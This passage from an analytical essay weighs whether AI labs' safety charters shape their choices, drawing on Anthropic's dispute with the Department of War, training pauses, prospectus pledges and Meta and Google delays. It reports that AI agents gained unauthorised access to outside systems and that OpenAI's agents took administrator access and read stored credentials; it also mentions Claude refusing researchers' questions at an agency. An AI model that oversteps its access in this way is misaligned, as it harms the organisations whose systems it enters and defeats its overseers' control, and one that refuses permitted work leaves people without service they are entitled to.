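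The loss may have been modest, because Anthropic sold Claude Fable 5 to other customers from June. Labs are also short of computing power, and a lab that can't serve everyone who wants its best model loses little by rationing it. We can't tell caution from scarcity without knowing whether Anthropic had enough computers to sell Mythos more widely. All three views can explain the decision, and so can ordinary profit-seeking if a serious attack using Mythos would have damaged the company's reputation.

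### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic faced a clearer choice in its dispute with the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. It had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the department's head, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's account.

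Anthropic then stood to lose much more by keeping those two limits. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later his department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. The order put more than direct sales at risk, because the government could also stop its contractors from using Claude.

Anthropic sued in two courts and got two different answers:

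- **California, August 2026:** A federal judge ruled for Anthropic. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge called the government's action "unlawful retaliation".
- **Washington, D.C., September 2026:** An appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one under a different law, which covers risks from "any person" and doesn't require bad intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the California ruling still blocks the broader designation.

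Anthropic had challenged the second ruling by 13 November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Unless and until it wins, contractors that rely on Claude for government work face legal risk and disruption.

This is the best evidence for the constraint view, because Anthropic's limits cost it little before Hegseth's ultimatum and a great deal afterwards, yet it didn't change them. The evidence is also better than usual because part of it comes from a court, which had no reason to flatter the company. The appeals court decided that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it campaigned publicly on AI safety, so Anthropic lost the business because of the refusal itself.

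A firm that weighed its goals against each other could have made the same choice if it valued the two limits highly enough. Anthropic may also have expected to win in court, or to gain customers and recruits who admired its stand. It had already loosened its terms for other national security work. Keeping the two limits while loosening other terms resembles the behavior of a firm that sets minimum standards for the gravest harms and makes trade-offs on everything else.

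The Department of War feared that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court thought this fear reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms. A limit that nobody can negotiate away protects outsiders, but it also means the customer can't rely on the product in every situation.

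In *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), corporate law scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg argue that Anthropic's and OpenAI's legal structures help explain their dealings with the Pentagon. Anthropic's trust helps govern the company but has no share of its profits, so Anthropic can't easily defend a controversial contract as a way of raising money for charity. OpenAI can, because its nonprofit parent owns shares and has announced $25 billion of spending on health, disease research and protection against AI risks. In Hart and Zingales's terms, OpenAI's structure makes it easier to treat good works as separable from the business.

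Their explanation is plausible, but two companies are too few to establish it, and these two also have different founders, staff and histories. OpenAI negotiated with the Pentagon over safety limits as well, so its structure didn't make it indifferent to them. Anthropic's purpose clause doesn't mention weapons or surveillance, so somebody had to decide that responsible development ruled them out, and different founders with the same clause might have signed.

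### Slowing down only if others do

A company can refuse a contract alone, but slowing the whole field is harder. Amodei made that distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate, the news agency ANI reported. On its own, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI joined his call for a slowdown.

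Anthropic's prospectus, filed six weeks later, keeps the same division. On Zvi's reading, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will pace development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Only the less demanding commitment is unconditional, as we would expect of a firm that weighs burdens against benefits. However, the benefits of the evaluators may outweigh the burden if they make it harder for labs to hide their progress from one another.

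The call for joint action is weak evidence of motives, since Gan's profit-seeking labs would also want a common rule. A firm that puts safety first should behave differently from a profit-seeking one when governments or rivals offer a binding rule that hurts it more than it hurts its competitors, but no such case has arisen yet.

Anthropic's business plan also puts pressure on its commitment to safety. The plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and according to Zvi, Anthropic claims in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. Anthropic also admitted that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The article quotes David Hsu of the Wharton School as saying that the company was asking investors to fund a race "while acknowledging that capability could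 outpace safety".

On the day of the listing, Amodei pledged to take as long as necessary and made a stricter promise: "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The Pentagon dispute was some evidence that Anthropic would resist political pressure, but there was less evidence that it would resist business pressure, because it had dropped its pausing pledge in February to keep up with competitors.

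Amodei's promise and the prospectus are compatible if Anthropic would refuse to release any model of its own that it doesn't trust, but wouldn't slow down merely because the field as a whole is moving too fast. The February policy is harder to reconcile with the promise. Suppose a rival is level with Anthropic, and Anthropic isn't confident that the model it is training will remain under human control. The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to pause, because it has no lead, but Amodei's promise still requires it to slow down. If the promise is serious, the obvious next step is to put the stricter rule back into the policy.

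### Meta and Google

Neither Meta nor Google has a founding charter that puts safety above profit, but both reported some restraint around the same time. In September 2026 ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had cited a delay to its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. Later that month Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted early access, 9to5Google reported. About a month later, Zvi noted that Argon was still in its evaluation period.

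Meta and Google also held models back, which shows what a large AI company might do without a charter. We therefore can't treat every delay at OpenAI or Anthropic as an effect of their charters. For example, if a lab with a charter delays a dangerous model by eight weeks, and a similar lab without one delays a similar model by six, the charter can explain at most two of the eight weeks. Nobody has published the figures needed for this comparison with real models.

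Charters didn't prevent accidents either. According to Not For Private Gain, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and OpenAI's case was the most serious.

The comparison could also make charters look less useful than they are. Anthropic hopes to influence its rivals, and if Meta delayed its model partly because its competitors had made such delays normal, then those competitors' charters indirectly caused some of Meta's restraint. Meta also has its own reasons to be careful, because a scandal could damage its other large businesses, while Anthropic gets almost all its revenue from AI.

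The Los Angeles Times cites Google as a less flattering precedent for all of these firms. Google's motto was "Don't be evil" when it listed its shares in 2004, and in 2011 the Federal Trade Commission accused it of deceiving users about their privacy. Google settled without admitting wrongdoing. A motto has no legal force, whereas OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and Anthropic's trustees elect most of its board. If charters matter, they should matter most when directors or trustees have to overrule managers. The clearest public examples are the two model delays that OpenAI's safety committee formally requested, and we don't know how much either one cost.

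### How much the record can tell us

| Episode | Likely cost of safety | What the firm did | Who reports it | Which view expected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rival provision, April 2025 | Customers lost to a less careful rival | Allowed itself to lower its requirements | OpenAI | Weighted objectives or service |
| Anthropic's new policy, February 2026 | Ground lost during a pause | Dropped its pledge to pause | Anthropic and the press | Weighted objectives or service, or a floor that the firm may rewrite |
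| Anthropic and the Pentagon, February 2026 onwards | Government business | Kept two limits | Courts and lawyers | Constraint |
| Anthropic's Mythos, 2026 | Sales to excluded customers | Restricted access | Anthropic | All three |
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of some training, and a longer delay to its largest run | Paused, then added monitoring | OpenAI | Weighted objectives, with attention shifting after an accident |
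| Anthropic's August pause | Several weeks of riskier training | Paused | Anthropic | Weighted objectives, with attention shifting after an accident |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days, then training without the internet | Paused, then changed its methods | OpenAI | Constraint or weighted objectives |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Weeks without an improved model | Withheld it and released a successor | OpenAI and the press | All three, and ordinary quality control |
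| Anthropic's call for joint slowing, September 2026 | Market position | Accepted evaluators alone, and made pacing depend on others | Amodei and the prospectus | Weighted objectives or service |
| Meta's delay and Google's restricted access, September 2026 | Early sales | Waited or limited access | The companies and the press | No charter needed |

The weighted-objectives view appears most often in the table, partly because it can fit any of these decisions with the right choice of weight. The constraint view makes predictions that are easier to prove wrong, so a correct one, as in the Pentagon dispute, is stronger evidence for it.

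The episodes are also closer to one case than to several independent ones. Most of the pauses followed the same summer's accidents, and each lab knew what the others were doing.

Labs had strong reasons to pause that had nothing to do with their missions, and a well-informed company that cared only about profit might have done much the same. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV, and any of them might consider legal action. OpenAI also had to protect itself, because its agents had gained administrator access to some of the company's own systems and read hundreds of stored credentials. Regulators were investigating, and customers were following events.

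Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a lab that puts safety first would pause after such an accident 95% of the time, and a lab that cares only about profit would do so 80% of the time. Someone who started out thinking the two kinds of lab equally likely should then put the chance that a pausing lab puts safety first at

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%.

The pause barely changes the observer's estimate of whether the lab puts safety first. If a safety-first lab would have refused the Pentagon's terms 60% of the time and a profit-seeking lab 15% of the time, the same calculation gives an 80% chance that a lab that refused puts safety first. One costly refusal that a profit-seeking lab would probably not have made is stronger evidence than several pauses that almost any lab would have made.

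The public record probably also contains too many delays and too few shortened tests, because labs choose what to announce. A company has good reason to publicize a delay for safety, especially when it is raising money or facing regulators, but no reason to mention that it cut its tests from six weeks to three. Its staff may not be allowed to mention it either. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how its safety committee delayed or halted models. To correct the bias, labs would also have to disclose the delays that their safety staff requested and didn't get.
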